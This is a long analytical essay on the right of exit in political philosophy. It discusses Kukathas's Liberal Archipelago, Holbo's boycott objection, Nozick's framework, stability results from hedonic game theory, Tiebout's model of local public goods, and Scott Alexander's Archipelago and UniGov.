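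### Why no group has a claim to self-determination

The regress of scale begins when someone grants a group the right to govern itself. Kukathas instead gives individuals the right to associate and dissociate, and groups exist because people use that right. A region that wants to leave a state therefore has no group right that a town inside it could also claim. Because his theory starts with individuals, it avoids the regress instead of following it down to them.

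Kukathas argues against group rights partly on the ground that groups change too much to hold them. In *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, he disputes Kymlicka's distinction between national minorities, which may claim self-government, and immigrant groups, which may not. National minorities are supposed to have a culture embodied in institutions such as schools and the media. Yet Malaysia's Chinese, who count as immigrants, have their own schools, newspapers, broadcasters and economic organisations. The Ngarrindjeri of South Australia count as a national minority, but many of them would have to learn the traditions they wanted to live by. The Pueblo Indians, several of whose languages are mutually unintelligible, united only twice in three hundred years, the second time in 1920 to defeat a bill in Congress that threatened their land.

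Kukathas infers that many supposed peoples are political alliances, often led by elites whose views differ from those of ordinary members. When some Ngarrindjeri women disputed politically sensitive claims about their own culture, the Aboriginal political leadership opposed them. A state that recognises such a group has to decide which faction represents the group, and it encourages people to describe themselves in whatever way will win them rights.

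He gives the existing state no special standing either. *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago* (Kavalski 2005) explains that, for Kukathas, neither local nor national communities deserve preservation for their own sake. He sees political communities as largely products of convention and geography, which people should respect only to the extent that changing them risks producing something worse. In the earlier example, then, the region's status as a people doesn't entitle it to insist on independence, nor does the state's sovereignty entitle it to insist on unity.

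The region and the town would still want different borders, however. Kukathas recommends "more straightforwardly utilitarian thinking" when a government has to draw boundaries or choose languages, within the limits of liberal institutions. He doesn't want the government to aim for a fair outcome, because the parties disagree about fairness and a group that loses may resent being told it deserved to. Whoever drew the border between the region and the town would therefore look for the one that did the least damage. Kukathas's approach stops the regress from being a dispute about rights, but someone still has to choose the border, and the losing side still has to live with that choice.

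A defender of peoples might not accept this. Margalit and Raz hold that a person's wellbeing depends on how her encompassing group fares, and Kymlicka argues that a minority can lose its culture simply because the majority outvotes it or outbids it for resources. He adds that a state can't be neutral, since it has to use some language and observe some public holidays. Kukathas grants that some culture will dominate, but he proposes benign neglect, under which the government doesn't aim at equal outcomes between cultures and accepts the consequences.

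Under benign neglect, nobody could force the James Bay Crees to adopt liberal customs, but they would have no right, as a people, to a territory or a veto over Quebec's departure from Canada. Kukathas recognises that governments may hold land which indigenous people say was stolen from them, and that neglect alone can't resolve such a dispute. But a claim for the return of stolen property is different from a claim to govern.

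A traditional community would in some respects do better under Kukathas's theory than under Kymlicka's. Levey (2004), reviewing *The Liberal Archipelago*, observes that Kukathas denies cultural rights but grants communities great authority to live as they please. They would have more power over their own members but less protection from outsiders. Kukathas points out that the two can be connected, because a group may restrict its members when it has no other defence against the wider society. If some members leave, the rest may be unable to sustain the old way of life.

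A defender of peoples could probably accept these terms for a compact group that owned its land and needed little from the majority, but not as a full account of what a small or dispossessed people is owed. If she wants more, she has to answer Kukathas's question about who decides which groups are peoples. His difficult cases mostly show that recognition is often unreliable, but they don't show that no group has a claim worth recognising.

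### When everyone else refuses to associate

The freedom that lets a person leave a group also lets other people refuse her company. In *Thinking About Groups* (2017), Holbo uses this to criticise what he calls the pure liberal theory, which holds that people may do together whatever each may do alone. He is discussing a book by the political theorist Jacob Levy, but the objection also applies to Kukathas.

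Holbo imagines a town where all the white families form a voluntary association and agree to have nothing to do with the one black family. No member will hire them, sell to them or be in the same room with them. The association also ostracises any white resident who breaks the agreement. The result resembles Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, except that no government imposes it. Every white family is using its freedom of association, and Holbo sees no reason why the arrangement would not last.

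A right of exit doesn't help the black family in the town, because they never belonged to the association that is excluding them. They could try another town, but its residents may have made a similar agreement. If enough communities in the archipelago did this, the family could leave any island and find none that would accept them, without anyone having violated the one right that Kukathas considers fundamental.

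One possible reply is that such boycotts tend to collapse. A shopkeeper who serves the family gains their business, and an employer who hires them gains workers whom competitors have turned away. The historical Jim Crow also relied heavily on legislation, which suggests that its supporters did not trust private prejudice to maintain it. But Holbo's association punishes anyone who breaks the boycott. If it includes most of the town, the shopkeeper stands to lose far more business than one family brings.

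Holbo considers requiring groups to follow liberal norms more closely the larger and more powerful they are, much as competition law restricts a monopoly more than a corner shop. A small religious order could still exclude whomever it liked, while an association of nearly everyone in town could not. He admits that this is much less clear than a simple rule of free association. It would also require someone to measure a group's power and stop it from excluding people, and Kukathas doesn't want any single authority to have that role over all the others.

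Kukathas's most general defence is that states have a poor record when they intervene in the lives of minorities, so a state powerful enough to break the boycott might do greater harm. Holbo agrees that central planners can be foolish or corrupt, but he notes that neighbours can be tyrants too. Black Americans under Jim Crow had good reason to welcome the federal government's intervention. Holbo doubts that any theory can settle in advance which danger is greater. If he is right, Kukathas may still have grounds for caution about state power but can't rule out intervention everywhere. The boycott example also shows that freedom to leave does not protect a person whom all the other groups exclude.

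### Who enforces exit

One objection to Kukathas's position is that a community might ignore its members' right to leave and lock them in. Kukathas has stated this objection more starkly than most of his critics. In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), he compares two imaginary societies whose founders agree that people own themselves and their property and that nobody may start the use of force. The societies differ over what to do about communities that reject these principles.

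In the Federation of Liberty, people leave a community alone unless it attacks outsiders, even if it keeps its members in ignorance or holds them captive. The community has no right to keep anyone, and nobody has to return a captive who escapes, but outsiders may not free captives by force. Kukathas acknowledges that even slavery might be lawful in this society, although in 1992 he had listed a ban on slavery among the limits on a community's authority.

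Suppose the farmer and his wife lock their daughter in the house. If she climbs out of a window and reaches the town, her parents can't demand her return. If she can't get out, the townspeople may broadcast advice to her, but they have no right to insist that her parents let her listen. She may appoint someone to rescue her, since that person would be acting in her defence. But she has to get a message out to do so, and no one may force his way in to ask whether she needs rescuing.

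The Union of Liberty avoids this result by enforcing the same principles everywhere. People may give up some liberties, but only by explicit agreement. Kukathas thinks the Union would have to shut down the Hutterites, Christian communities in North America that hold property in common. As he describes them, they do not make their members aware that they may reject membership. Provinces could not impose tariffs either. Because people disagree about what liberty requires, the Union also needs a central judicial body whose interpretation is final, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture it.

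He sees no third possibility and chooses the Federation, though he calls the choice "not, in the end, a happy one". His main reason is that nobody should create a power from which no one can appeal. He adds that a strong central authority might not protect liberty anyway, since the United States began with a constitution that permitted slavery. He also notes that the most notable defender of union, evidently Lincoln, would have preserved slavery to keep the country together.

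Outsiders in the Federation could still put peaceful pressure on a community. In his earlier exchange with Kymlicka, Kukathas mentioned offering sanctuary to dissenters, campaigning against illiberal practices and withdrawing resources. Sanctuary helps people who can reach it. Public criticism might persuade a community that depends on its neighbours' goodwill, but it is unlikely to affect one that wants no contact with them. The right to leave is therefore least secure in the communities most determined to stop people leaving.

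The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester rejects the choice between the two societies. He objects that Kukathas has no theory of liberty and no coherent account of aggression, and that the Federation is not libertarian even on a basic understanding of the term. He also disputes that enforcing liberty must lead to a monopoly legal system. If several legal systems could protect the same liberty, a captive might be rescued without anyone setting up a supreme court. Kukathas worries that separate authorities would interpret liberty differently, and a community that wanted to keep its members would prefer the interpretation that let it do so.

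There also seems to be room for an authority that enforces only exit. It would take no position on whether the Hutterites shared their property, and it would not need a complete account of liberty. But it would have to enter closed communities to find out whether anyone wanted to leave, and it would have to decide at what age a child's wish to leave should count. Kukathas notes that communities disagree widely about when childhood ends. Scott Alexander gives the task of protecting exit to a central government. Kukathas would have the same reason to distrust that government as he has to distrust the Union's court, since a powerful group could capture it and nobody could appeal against its decisions.

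## Nozick's framework and whether free movement settles down

Kukathas is mainly concerned with what communities may do to people who haven't left. Nearly thirty years before *The Liberal Archipelago*, Robert Nozick asked in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) which communities would remain if everyone could leave for somewhere better. The rest of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. The last chapter starts from a thought experiment in which the right to leave has no limits, and it doesn't rely on the book's moral arguments for liberty.

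### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick asks his reader to imagine a world to live in and its other inhabitants. Each inhabitant has the same power as the reader, and can stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants are just as free to go. He calls a world an "association" if everyone in it may leave for any other such world they can imagine, and an "east-berlin" if some may not.

An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather join and that they believe would last. Without the requirement that the alternative would last, hardly any association would be stable, because someone could always imagine a better one with themselves as king. But a king who exploits his subjects will lose them, since they can all move to a copy of his kingdom without him. A ruling clique would lose its subjects in the same way. A stable association can't contain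 a smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. Nozick relates this condition to the core, the game theorists' name for the outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone.

A tyrant might get around the condition by imagining people who most want to be his slaves. Nozick therefore stipulates that nobody may design a world's inhabitants in a way she knows will make them prefer that world. Real communities aren't bound by this rule, so a village can raise a girl like Kukathas's Fatima to want the life it has planned for her. If it does, her decision to stay is weaker evidence that the life is good for her.

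### What each member would receive

Nozick next considers the terms on which an association would admit someone. Suppose a village would gain 100 units a year if a certain doctor lived there. It will not offer her more than 100, because it would then be better off without her. If it offers her 70, another village that values her equally can offer 80, and the bidding should continue until she receives close to 100. The villages can't conspire to keep their offers low, since she can always imagine one more village. In a stable association, then, each member receives her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to the others. Economists reach the same conclusion about wages when many firms compete for a worker.

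Members can depart from this result if they all agree. They may divide everything equally, for example, and anyone who objects will leave for a world of people who share her view. Nozick admits that the principle they agree on might be "quite atrocious". Members may also give away part of what they receive. A person who can contribute little, perhaps because she is ill, has no claim in the model beyond what the others agree to or choose to give. Nozick points out that she may still gain more from an association than it gives up for her, because she can benefit greatly from other people's company while they sacrifice almost nothing to provide it.

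Nozick called these arguments "intuitive and overly simple", and he was not sure that any stable worlds existed. For example, if a community of n members shared an income of n² units equally, ten members would receive 10 units each and eleven would receive 11 each. Everyone would want to move to a larger community, and because imagined communities have no maximum size, the movement would never end.

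The same numbers conflict with the claim about marginal contributions. Nine members would have had 81 units, so each of the ten adds 19. Paying all ten their marginal contributions would take 190 units, but they have only 100. Where people produce much more together than apart, a community can't pay everyone what it would lose if they left.

### The framework in the actual world

In place of imagined worlds, Nozick proposes a wide range of real communities that people can "enter if they are admitted, leave if they wish to". He calls this the framework. His main reason is that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the baseball player Yogi Berra, the Buddha and several dozen others, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for each of them.

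Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, Nozick doubts that anybody could design it in advance. He prefers what he calls a filter device, in which people try out many communities, leave or modify the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. He expects communities to "wax and wane", so he sees turnover as how the framework improves them.

The communities need not be libertarian. One may restrict books or sexual behaviour, and a communist one may refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing while she lives there. Nozick allows this even if almost everyone prefers communism and no other kind of community can survive. The dissenter must then conform, but Nozick thinks nobody has violated her rights, because she has no right to other people's help in living differently. He thinks a nation must let people opt out, and he attributes the difference to the fact that members of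 a small community meet face to face. This requires a line between a large community and a small nation, so the problem of size returns.

Nozick lists four ways in which real communities differ from imagined ones. Nobody can create the neighbours she wants, so a community may fail because too few people want to live in it. Communities affect one another, and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Learning about other communities takes effort, and moving costs money. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, so somebody has to enforce freedom of movement. He also warns that when people can't fully achieve an ideal, the closest approximation may be worse than something quite different. If that is true here, the appeal of the imagined worlds is not enough to recommend the framework.

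### Who has to agree to a move

Game theorists have since studied whether a fixed set of people, who can't imagine new neighbours into existence, would settle into groups. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, modelled people who care about which group they belong to as well as what they consume. They found that an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, may require transfers between groups. Under Nozick's framework, a community may choose to make such a transfer, but the state may not compel it to.

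Later models usually assume that people care only about who else is in their group, which makes the problem a hedonic game. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, define several kinds of stability for a division of people into groups, which differ in who has to agree before someone moves.

Let π be a division of everyone into groups, and let π(i) be the group that contains person i. Let C be any other group in π, or an empty place where i could live alone. If i joins C, the group becomes C ∪ {i}. X ≻ᵢ Y means that i prefers group X to group Y.

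Nash stability assumes free exit and free entry. A division is Nash stable if nobody would rather be somewhere else, meaning that there is no person i and group C for which C ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i), where π(i) is i's current group.

Under individual stability, exit is free but entry requires the consent of the receiving group. A move by person i to group C now requires that i prefers joining C to staying in their current group (C ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i)) and that no member j of C prefers C to C ∪ {i}. The division is individually stable if no such move exists.

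Under contractual individual stability, a move also needs the consent of the people left behind. It must leave none of them worse off, so no remaining member k may prefer π(i) to π(i) without i. A division is contractually individually stable if no move meets all three requirements.

Two people are enough to show the difference between free entry and entry by consent. Suppose A wants to live with B, and B wants to live alone. If both can move as they like, A moves in, B moves out, A follows, and they never stop, so neither living together nor living apart is Nash stable. If A needs B's permission to move in, B refuses, so living apart is individually stable, even though A still wants to live with B. If B also needed A's permission to move out, living together would be stable too, because A would refuse and B could not leave.

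### Three people who never settle

Consent to entry is not always enough. Take three people with these preferences:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 2 | with 3 | alone | all three together |
| 2 | with 3 | with 1 | alone | all three together |
| 3 | with 1 | with 2 | alone | all three together |

If persons 1 and 2 live together and 3 lives alone, 2 would rather live with 3, and 3 would rather have company than be alone, so 2 leaves and 3 lets her in. Now 3 would rather live with 1, who is alone and agrees. Then 1 would rather live with 2, who is now alone and also agrees, and the three are back where they started. If everyone lives alone, any two of them gain by moving in together, and if all three live together, each would rather leave, so no arrangement is individually stable.

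If the person left behind can veto the move, person 1 will stop person 2 from leaving her for person 3, because living with 2 is her first choice and she would otherwise be alone. The pair of 1 and 2 is therefore contractually individually stable, and so are the other two pairs, for the same reason. In each case, one person has her first choice, her partner would rather leave, and the third person lives alone.

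Nozick's definition of stability gives no consistent answer in this example if the three care about nobody else. Here, a pair is stable if neither member would rather be in another stable pair. Suppose {1,2} is stable. Then {2,3} must be unstable, or 2 would leave {1,2} for it. But {2,3} can only be unstable if {1,3} is stable and attracts 3. If {1,3} is stable, {1,2} must be unstable, or 1 would leave {1,3} for it. This contradicts the assumption that {1,2} is stable. Assuming that {1,2} is unstable leads to a contradiction in the same way. Nozick recognised that defining a stable group by comparing it with other stable groups was circular, but he found no satisfactory replacement.

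Giving every member of both the old group and the new group a veto over a person's move guarantees a stable arrangement for any number of people, whatever their preferences. Each permitted move makes the mover better off and nobody worse off, so the arrangement can't return to an earlier state. Since a finite population can divide itself in only finitely many ways, the moves must end. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) compares this rule with many others, including rules that require majority approval from the old group, the new group or both. Of the standard rules it discusses, only unanimous consent from both groups guarantees a stable outcome. Even under that rule, in the games it studies, a badly chosen sequence of moves that starts with everyone alone may need exponentially many steps, although a well-chosen one can finish in a number of steps proportional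 to the population.

Nozick's framework matches individual stability, since people may leave as they wish but need permission to enter. Free exit can therefore keep a community from lasting even when everyone is rational, knows what the others want and can move at no cost. Giving those left behind a veto on departure would always let people settle, but a world with that rule is what Nozick calls an east-berlin.

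Endless movement damages the framework less than it may seem to, because a town is more than a particular set of people. Half its residents may leave and be replaced over twenty years, while the council, the school and the flood wall remain. Such movement is a bigger threat to a small commune whose members joined to live with one another. Nozick could also welcome some movement as part of the filter. But the three people aren't filtering anything, because after three moves they are back in the arrangement they began with and nobody has discovered a better way to live.

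Several things could stop the cycle without a formal veto. Person 2 would stay if her moving costs exceeded what she would gain by exchanging 1 for 3. Nozick counted moving costs among the real world's defects, but they can also hold a community together. She might also stay if she foresaw that 3 would soon desert her, though people in these models move whenever they would benefit immediately. Or 1 and 2 could promise at the outset not to separate unless both agreed. Nozick would let people bind themselves by contract, even into slavery, so his framework could include communities that people may freely join but not freely leave.

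### How often stable groups exist

In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) studied whether the problem in the three-person example is common in large populations with random preferences. In their model, each person's liking for each other person is drawn independently from a range between −1 and 1, and people value a group by adding up their likings for its members. As the population grows, the chance that any Nash-stable division exists falls towards zero. So in a large population with free entry as well as free exit, somebody almost certainly wants to move, however people arrange themselves.

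When entry needs consent, by contrast, an algorithm designed by Bullinger and Kraiczy almost always finds an individually stable division in a large random population. It first forms small clusters of people who like one another a great deal, then merges clusters, and finally adds the people left over. Group size grows only with the logarithm of the population, so squaring the number of people roughly doubles the size of a group. Cases like the three people with circular preferences therefore seem to be unusual in such populations.

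The algorithm achieves stability partly because no other group will take people who want to leave, which is less encouraging for them. In the division it produces, every person has at least one objector in every group other than her own, and a single objection is enough to keep her out. Nobody has a reason to live alone either, because everyone is at least as well off in their group as they would be alone. Their situation resembles that of the family Holbo imagined, shut out by a town's voluntary boycott, except that here the refusals come from chance dislikes and everyone belongs to some group.

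Independent random likings also describe most people poorly, because people tend to like those who like them. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that if likings add up in this way and are always mutual, so that A values B exactly as much as B values A, a Nash-stable division always exists. Suppose somebody moves to a group that she values 3 units more than her old one. Her old and new companions also gain 3 units between them, so the total for the whole population rises by 6. Every such move raises the total, which can't rise for ever, so people must eventually stop moving. The chase between A and B was possible only because one wanted the other's company and the feeling was not mutual.

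Free movement is also more likely to settle down when people generally tend to like one another. Bullinger and Kraiczy found that when the random likings have a positive average, a single group containing everyone is almost certain to be Nash stable in a large population. That group would replace the many separate communities Nozick hoped for. Separate communities are easiest to sustain when people like some of their fellows and dislike others, but that is also when free entry makes it hardest for anyone to settle.

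### Tiebout's towns

Economists came to the question of free movement by studying taxes. By the 1950s, Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could show how much people wanted a public good such as national defence, because people who benefit whether or not they pay have a reason to understate how much they want it. Households have the same reason to understate the value of a town flood wall if officials tax each one according to what it says the wall is worth.

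In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) replied that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live. A family that cares about schools moves to a town that spends heavily on them, and a golfer may prefer one with a municipal course. In his model, each town offers a fixed combination of taxes and services, and people move to the one they like best. In Hirschman's terms, they rely on exit alone, not voice.

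Tiebout made seven assumptions. People can move freely and know what every town offers. They have many towns to choose from and live on dividends, so they needn't stay near a job. One town's services don't affect its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, at which it provides its services at the lowest cost per resident. It tries to attract people when it is below that size and to shed them when it is above. In Tiebout's example, a town's 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600. It can't double its population, because it would then need 1,000 yards, so others who want to live there have to accept the next best place.

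Tiebout also described what he called a more severe model, which removes the ideal size and allows infinitely many towns, each with a different pattern of spending. Everyone can then find a town that suits them exactly, because there can be as many towns as people. He dismissed this as "the trite one of making each person his own municipal government". His series of ever more closely matched towns thus ends where the regress of scale does, with one person, but he took this as a sign that the model was unrealistic. The fixed supply of beach keeps his towns larger than that.

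A quarter of a century later, Bewley (1981), in *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, made the theory rigorous. He proved that people settle into an efficient equilibrium under suitable assumptions, but found that those assumptions make local public goods essentially private. Tiebout's severe model makes one such assumption, that twice as many residents need twice as many services. A resident who leaves such a town takes her share of the costs with her, so her neighbours' taxes stay the same. A flood wall, however, costs the same regardless of how many people live behind it. If a thousand households pay 1,000 each and two hundred of them leave, the rest have to pay 1,250 each.

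When Bewley relaxed the assumptions in various ways, he found cases with no equilibrium and cases with an inefficient one. He concluded that economists could not build a satisfactory general theory on Tiebout's idea. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz, 1982) also finds efficiency only under fairly restrictive assumptions, and notes that people may otherwise end up in the wrong communities.

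Whether an equilibrium exists depends a good deal on how economists model the towns. In *Existence of Equilibrium and Stratification in Local and Hierarchical Tiebout Economies*, Nechyba (1997) proved that one exists in a model with property taxes and voting, without the major restrictions that earlier proofs had needed. He also identified conditions under which people sort themselves into communities by wealth as well as by the services they want. In a real town, a newcomer has to buy or rent a home, so entry is not free in the sense that Nash stability requires. High prices can keep people out much as a residents' vote would, starting with the poor.

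## Alexander's Archipelago and its central government

Kukathas would not let anyone force a closed community to open, and Nozick wanted somebody to enforce freedom of movement but gave little detail. The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave that task to a central government with an army. He described it in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, an essay posted on his blog Slate Star Codex on 7 June 2014.

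Alexander wanted to avoid endless arguments about which harms justify state intervention. Liberalism lets people do as they like unless they harm others. This rule is fairly easy to apply if harm means only violence and theft, a version he calls the Strict Principle of Harm. But a tobacco advertisement does harm indirectly by leading more people to smoke. Once indirect harms count, under what he calls the Loose Principle, a conservative can ask the state to ban gay marriage and a progressive can ask it to ban religious schools. Alexander thought the more powerful side wins such arguments. He still thought indirect harms were real. For example, while on a diet, he had been unable to resist the free donuts his colleagues left in the doctors' lounge.

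His answer, atomic communitarianism, applies liberalism to communities. People who want a society without pornography, or without donuts at work, can live in one together, as long as they let other communities live differently.

### Islands, charters and UniGov

The essay imagines that a wizard discovers an archipelago of empty islands. He offers directions and a free galleon to any group of friends large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start a colony that bans sexual deviancy, followers of Ayn Rand start one without business regulation, and dieters start one without open boxes of donuts. A colony usually has a charter that states its ideals and its system of government, which may be anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy. The colony asks that only people who agree with its ideals enter.

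Because the islands are empty, the founders take nobody's land. Like seceders, they leave as a group and make binding rules, but their former country keeps all its territory. A new colony also contains nobody who voted against creating it, so the disputes that troubled the Jura and Catalonia don't arise.

The wizard then joins the colonies in a united government, UniGov, and gives it more powers as problems occur to him. It bans war between communities and keeps a jointly funded military to stop invasions. It uses the same military against a community that harms others across its borders, for example by emitting carbon. It lets each community decide how much information to accept from the rest, so nobody may broadcast sexist films to an island that doesn't want them. It flies out anyone who wants to leave, regulates how parents bring up children, and taxes people who move to avoid paying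 for services they have used. It also governs its own capital and supplies galleons to groups who want to found new communities.

Alexander thinks this is very little government. Apart from its role in child-rearing and taxation, he regards UniGov as the "night watchman state" that libertarians want. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 essay on Substack, goes further and describes UniGov's only task as making every society respect the right of exit. It compares UniGov to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would lose its credibility in Iran if feminists used it to promote their cause there. But UniGov also has policies on carbon and foreign films, and late in his essay, while discussing racial segregation, Alexander adds a tax on wealthier communities to help poorer ones.

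### What the daughter needs

Even guaranteeing exit alone takes a good deal of government. In Alexander's example, conservative Christians tired of the secular world found a community called Christiantopia. They are happy there, but one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She goes to a UniGov embassy, asks for a free ticket, and flies the next day to an island of lesbian separatists. UniGov "burns their city and salts their field" if anyone in Christiantopia obstructs her, threatens her family or coerces her in the slightest.

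| What the daughter needs | What UniGov must be able to do | What Christiantopia gives up |
|---|---|---|
| To know that she can leave | Teach every child about the other communities | Full control of its children's education |
| Protection from abuse while she grows up | Enforce laws on child-rearing | The final say over family life |
| Somewhere safe to ask | Keep an embassy within her reach | The power to keep UniGov's officials away |
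| A way out | Fly her to another island, whatever her parents want | The power to keep her |
| A place that will take her | Run a capital that admits everyone | Taxes |
| Freedom from threats | Investigate coercion and punish it | Its protection from outside force |

Alexander added the teaching because free passage alone would not help a child who was too young to know she could leave, or who had learned to think of leaving as a betrayal. He doesn't say how old a child must be before UniGov will grant her request to leave. If the embassy would fly out a ten-year-old after a quarrel with her parents, UniGov would in effect have custody of every child. If she had to wait until eighteen, she might spend years in a place she had already asked to leave.

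The capital fills a gap in Kukathas's theory. Communities in the Archipelago may restrict immigration, so the separatists and every other island could turn the daughter away. The capital would still admit her and the boycotted black family in Holbo's example, though it might be the only place that did.

Burning the city is surely a joke, but UniGov does need some penalty. Any penalty on a whole city also hurts people who obstructed nobody, including the daughter's family and anyone else hoping to leave. Arresting whoever locked the door would be fairer, but UniGov would need police who could enter homes in Christiantopia and detain its citizens. The milder punishment would therefore interfere more with the community's everyday government.

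UniGov would also have to decide what counts as coercion. A father who bars the door is plainly coercing his daughter, but a mother who says she will never speak to her daughter again if she leaves may only be using her own freedom of association. *The Archipelago*, a short 2026 post on the blog Survey & Range, argues that consent greatly complicates such designs because it is hard to separate from persuasion, power and desire. Forbidding the mother's threat would require UniGov to police family arguments, while allowing it would let a community make leaving very painful without breaking the rules.

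### Keeping ideas out and letting the teacher in

Christiantopia can refuse other islands' films but must admit UniGov's teacher. These rules are consistent because the ban on unwanted information applies only to other communities. A woman who rejects modern technology can live on an island without televisions, but her son will learn in class that other islands have them. Alexander could defend this difference by saying that she chose the island and her son did not. Even so, the community has the least control over information in bringing up its children, which is where a religious community is likely to want it most.

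The content of the class is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay. The class has to give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", so UniGov must decide which beliefs count as brainwashing. Some parents in Christiantopia would count evolution, and Atheistopia, another of Alexander's islands, might count the resurrection. Earlier, Alexander insisted that liberalism needs a neutral principle, one that doesn't let any philosophy judge the others. A teacher could stay close to neutral while describing the other islands and giving directions to the embassy, but not while teaching a view of the world.

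The rule on cross-border harm has a similar problem. The islands were supposed to end the dispute about indirect harms by letting each community adopt its own answer, but two islands that disagree about a harm between them need a single answer. Alexander's example of carbon is relatively easy because scientists can measure it. But a puritan island might complain about a casino on a neighbouring island, where its young men lose their wages at weekends. That harm is as indirect as the harm from tobacco advertising, and UniGov would have to rule on it.

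UniGov's tax on leavers requires it to judge motives too. Alexander meant the tax for parents who move to a heavily taxed community for its schools and leave once their children have grown up. UniGov would charge them higher taxes after they leave and use the money to subsidize the community with the schools. He saw that this might make the lesbian separatist pay Christiantopia, which had oppressed her, so he suggested that the money could go to UniGov instead. But then she would still pay for leaving, and the community with the schools would get nothing back. To tax the parents and exempt her, UniGov would have to find out why each person moved.

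### How much self-rule remains

The communities still decide a great deal. Christiantopia can choose its form of government, its religion, its economic system and its laws on sex and speech, and it can refuse newcomers. An American state can't become a monarchy, establish a church or turn away citizens of other states, so in these respects Christiantopia has more self-rule than Texas. It has less in education, because Archipelago's central government sends a teacher to every child and the US federal government doesn't.

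However, Christiantopia has no clear say in how much power UniGov takes. Critics of the essay have asked who would serve in and control UniGov's military and who would write the curriculum, and have complained that residents pay taxes to UniGov without representation. Alexander calls UniGov a united government, which suggests that the communities take some part in it, but he never mentions a vote and has the wizard make the rules.

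The essay also provides no way for a community to withdraw from UniGov. People can move from one island to another, and a group can settle a new one, but UniGov governs all of them. Alexander therefore stops the regress of scale by placing a supreme authority above the communities and letting individuals leave any community below it. The communities have only as much self-determination as UniGov allows. Kukathas rejected this kind of hierarchy and described an archipelago with no supreme authority.

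In what seems to be an earlier version of the essay, Alexander (2014) recalls ruling an archipelago in an online role-playing game that he started in about 2011, before he knew of Nozick's framework. About two dozen players founded small states, including a socialist commune and a copy of Plato's Republic in a giant cave, under a world government that protected each from the others. Alexander gave himself absolute power, and another player won election as a figurehead. After about a year, two or so of the leading players left, some of the others disliked how much he was shaping the game's history, and the game then went quiet. The game is slight evidence about real societies, but its players could at least escape the world government by quitting.

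### Would residents be proud of UniGov?

In Alexander's "fantasy", the Christians and the capitalists are all "extraordinarily patriotic" about the Archipelago, because it lets them stay different when they would otherwise face irresistible pressure to conform. The Christians don't see UniGov as a body of atheists trying to steal their children, and the capitalists don't see it as a socialist plot to tax them. He compares Christiantopia and Atheistopia to the Republican and Democratic parties, which are rivals but belong to the same country and are proud of it.

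He has a point, since a small sect may have more to fear from a powerful neighbour than from UniGov, and one that remembers persecution might be grateful for protection. But that protection consists largely of preventing invasions, which the sect's members may not notice, whereas they would notice a child leaving. Parents who believed that their daughter had lost her soul would have to feel proud of the government that paid for her to leave.

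The writer David Chapman thinks the main ideological obstacle to an archipelago is universalism, the idea that meanings must be the same for everyone, everywhere. In *Archipelago*, an unfinished page of his online book *Meaningness*, he blames universalism for the American culture war and suggests that it may weaken as Generation X takes over from the Baby Boomers. A Christian who wants to save everyone is a universalist, and so is a socialist who thinks exploitation is wrong on every island. Both could be as illiberal as they liked on their own islands, but to be patriotic about UniGov they would have to accept that other islands may go on doing what they consider evil.

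Real communities of this kind also clash with governments over much smaller matters than their children. In his 2025 post *Highlights From The Comments On Liberalism And Communities*, Alexander quotes a reader who points out that the Amish took a dispute about septic tanks to the United States Supreme Court in 2021.

### The right to found a community

UniGov ends every class by reminding children that if they can gather enough support, it will give them a galleon to found a community of their own. This matters because a person's existing choices may all be bad. Critics have argued that the offer would break up the communities. They say even convinced monarchists tend to imagine themselves as the king or someone close to him, so people would sail away whenever the rules began to hurt them, until each island had one or two inhabitants.

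If dissenters on each island could always leave to found another, the regress of scale would return, with groups sailing away instead of holding referendums. Alexander's condition that a colony must be able to support itself stops this splitting before it reaches the individual. A few dozen people might manage if they were content to farm and fish, but they would need a far larger population to make their own medicines. A lone dissenter has to choose among the existing islands until she finds enough people who agree with her to found a new one.

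A large community also offers advantages that a new colony would lack, such as a common language, a big market and cities where specialists can find one another. Someone who depends on these has little to gain by leaving unless another large community will take her, and may do better to stay and argue for change. UniGov could provide whatever works best on a large scale and leave the rest to the islands. But then it would be much more than a night-watchman state, and residents would need a voice in it even more because it would be hard to live without.

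The islands might also run out. Alexander acknowledges that the real world has no vast frontier of unsettled land. Once every island had inhabitants, the founders of a new community would have to take land from somebody, and the disputes about secession would return. Alexander offers the Archipelago as a pure case for comparison. It shows how much government a guarantee of exit would need even if nobody had to fight over territory. Critics therefore seem too harsh when they conclude that we can learn nothing about politics from a thought experiment that needs a wizard and empty land.

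### Would people leave?

Alexander doubts that many people would use their right to leave. In the last part of *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, he notes that Americans can buy a fairly cheap passport and go anywhere that will admit them. Canada is next door and has an equally developed economy and policies that many Americans prefer, yet almost nobody moves there for those policies. Moving between the fifty states is easier still, but few people do it for political reasons. Even a free ticket wouldn't replace the homes, jobs, friends and families that people would leave behind.

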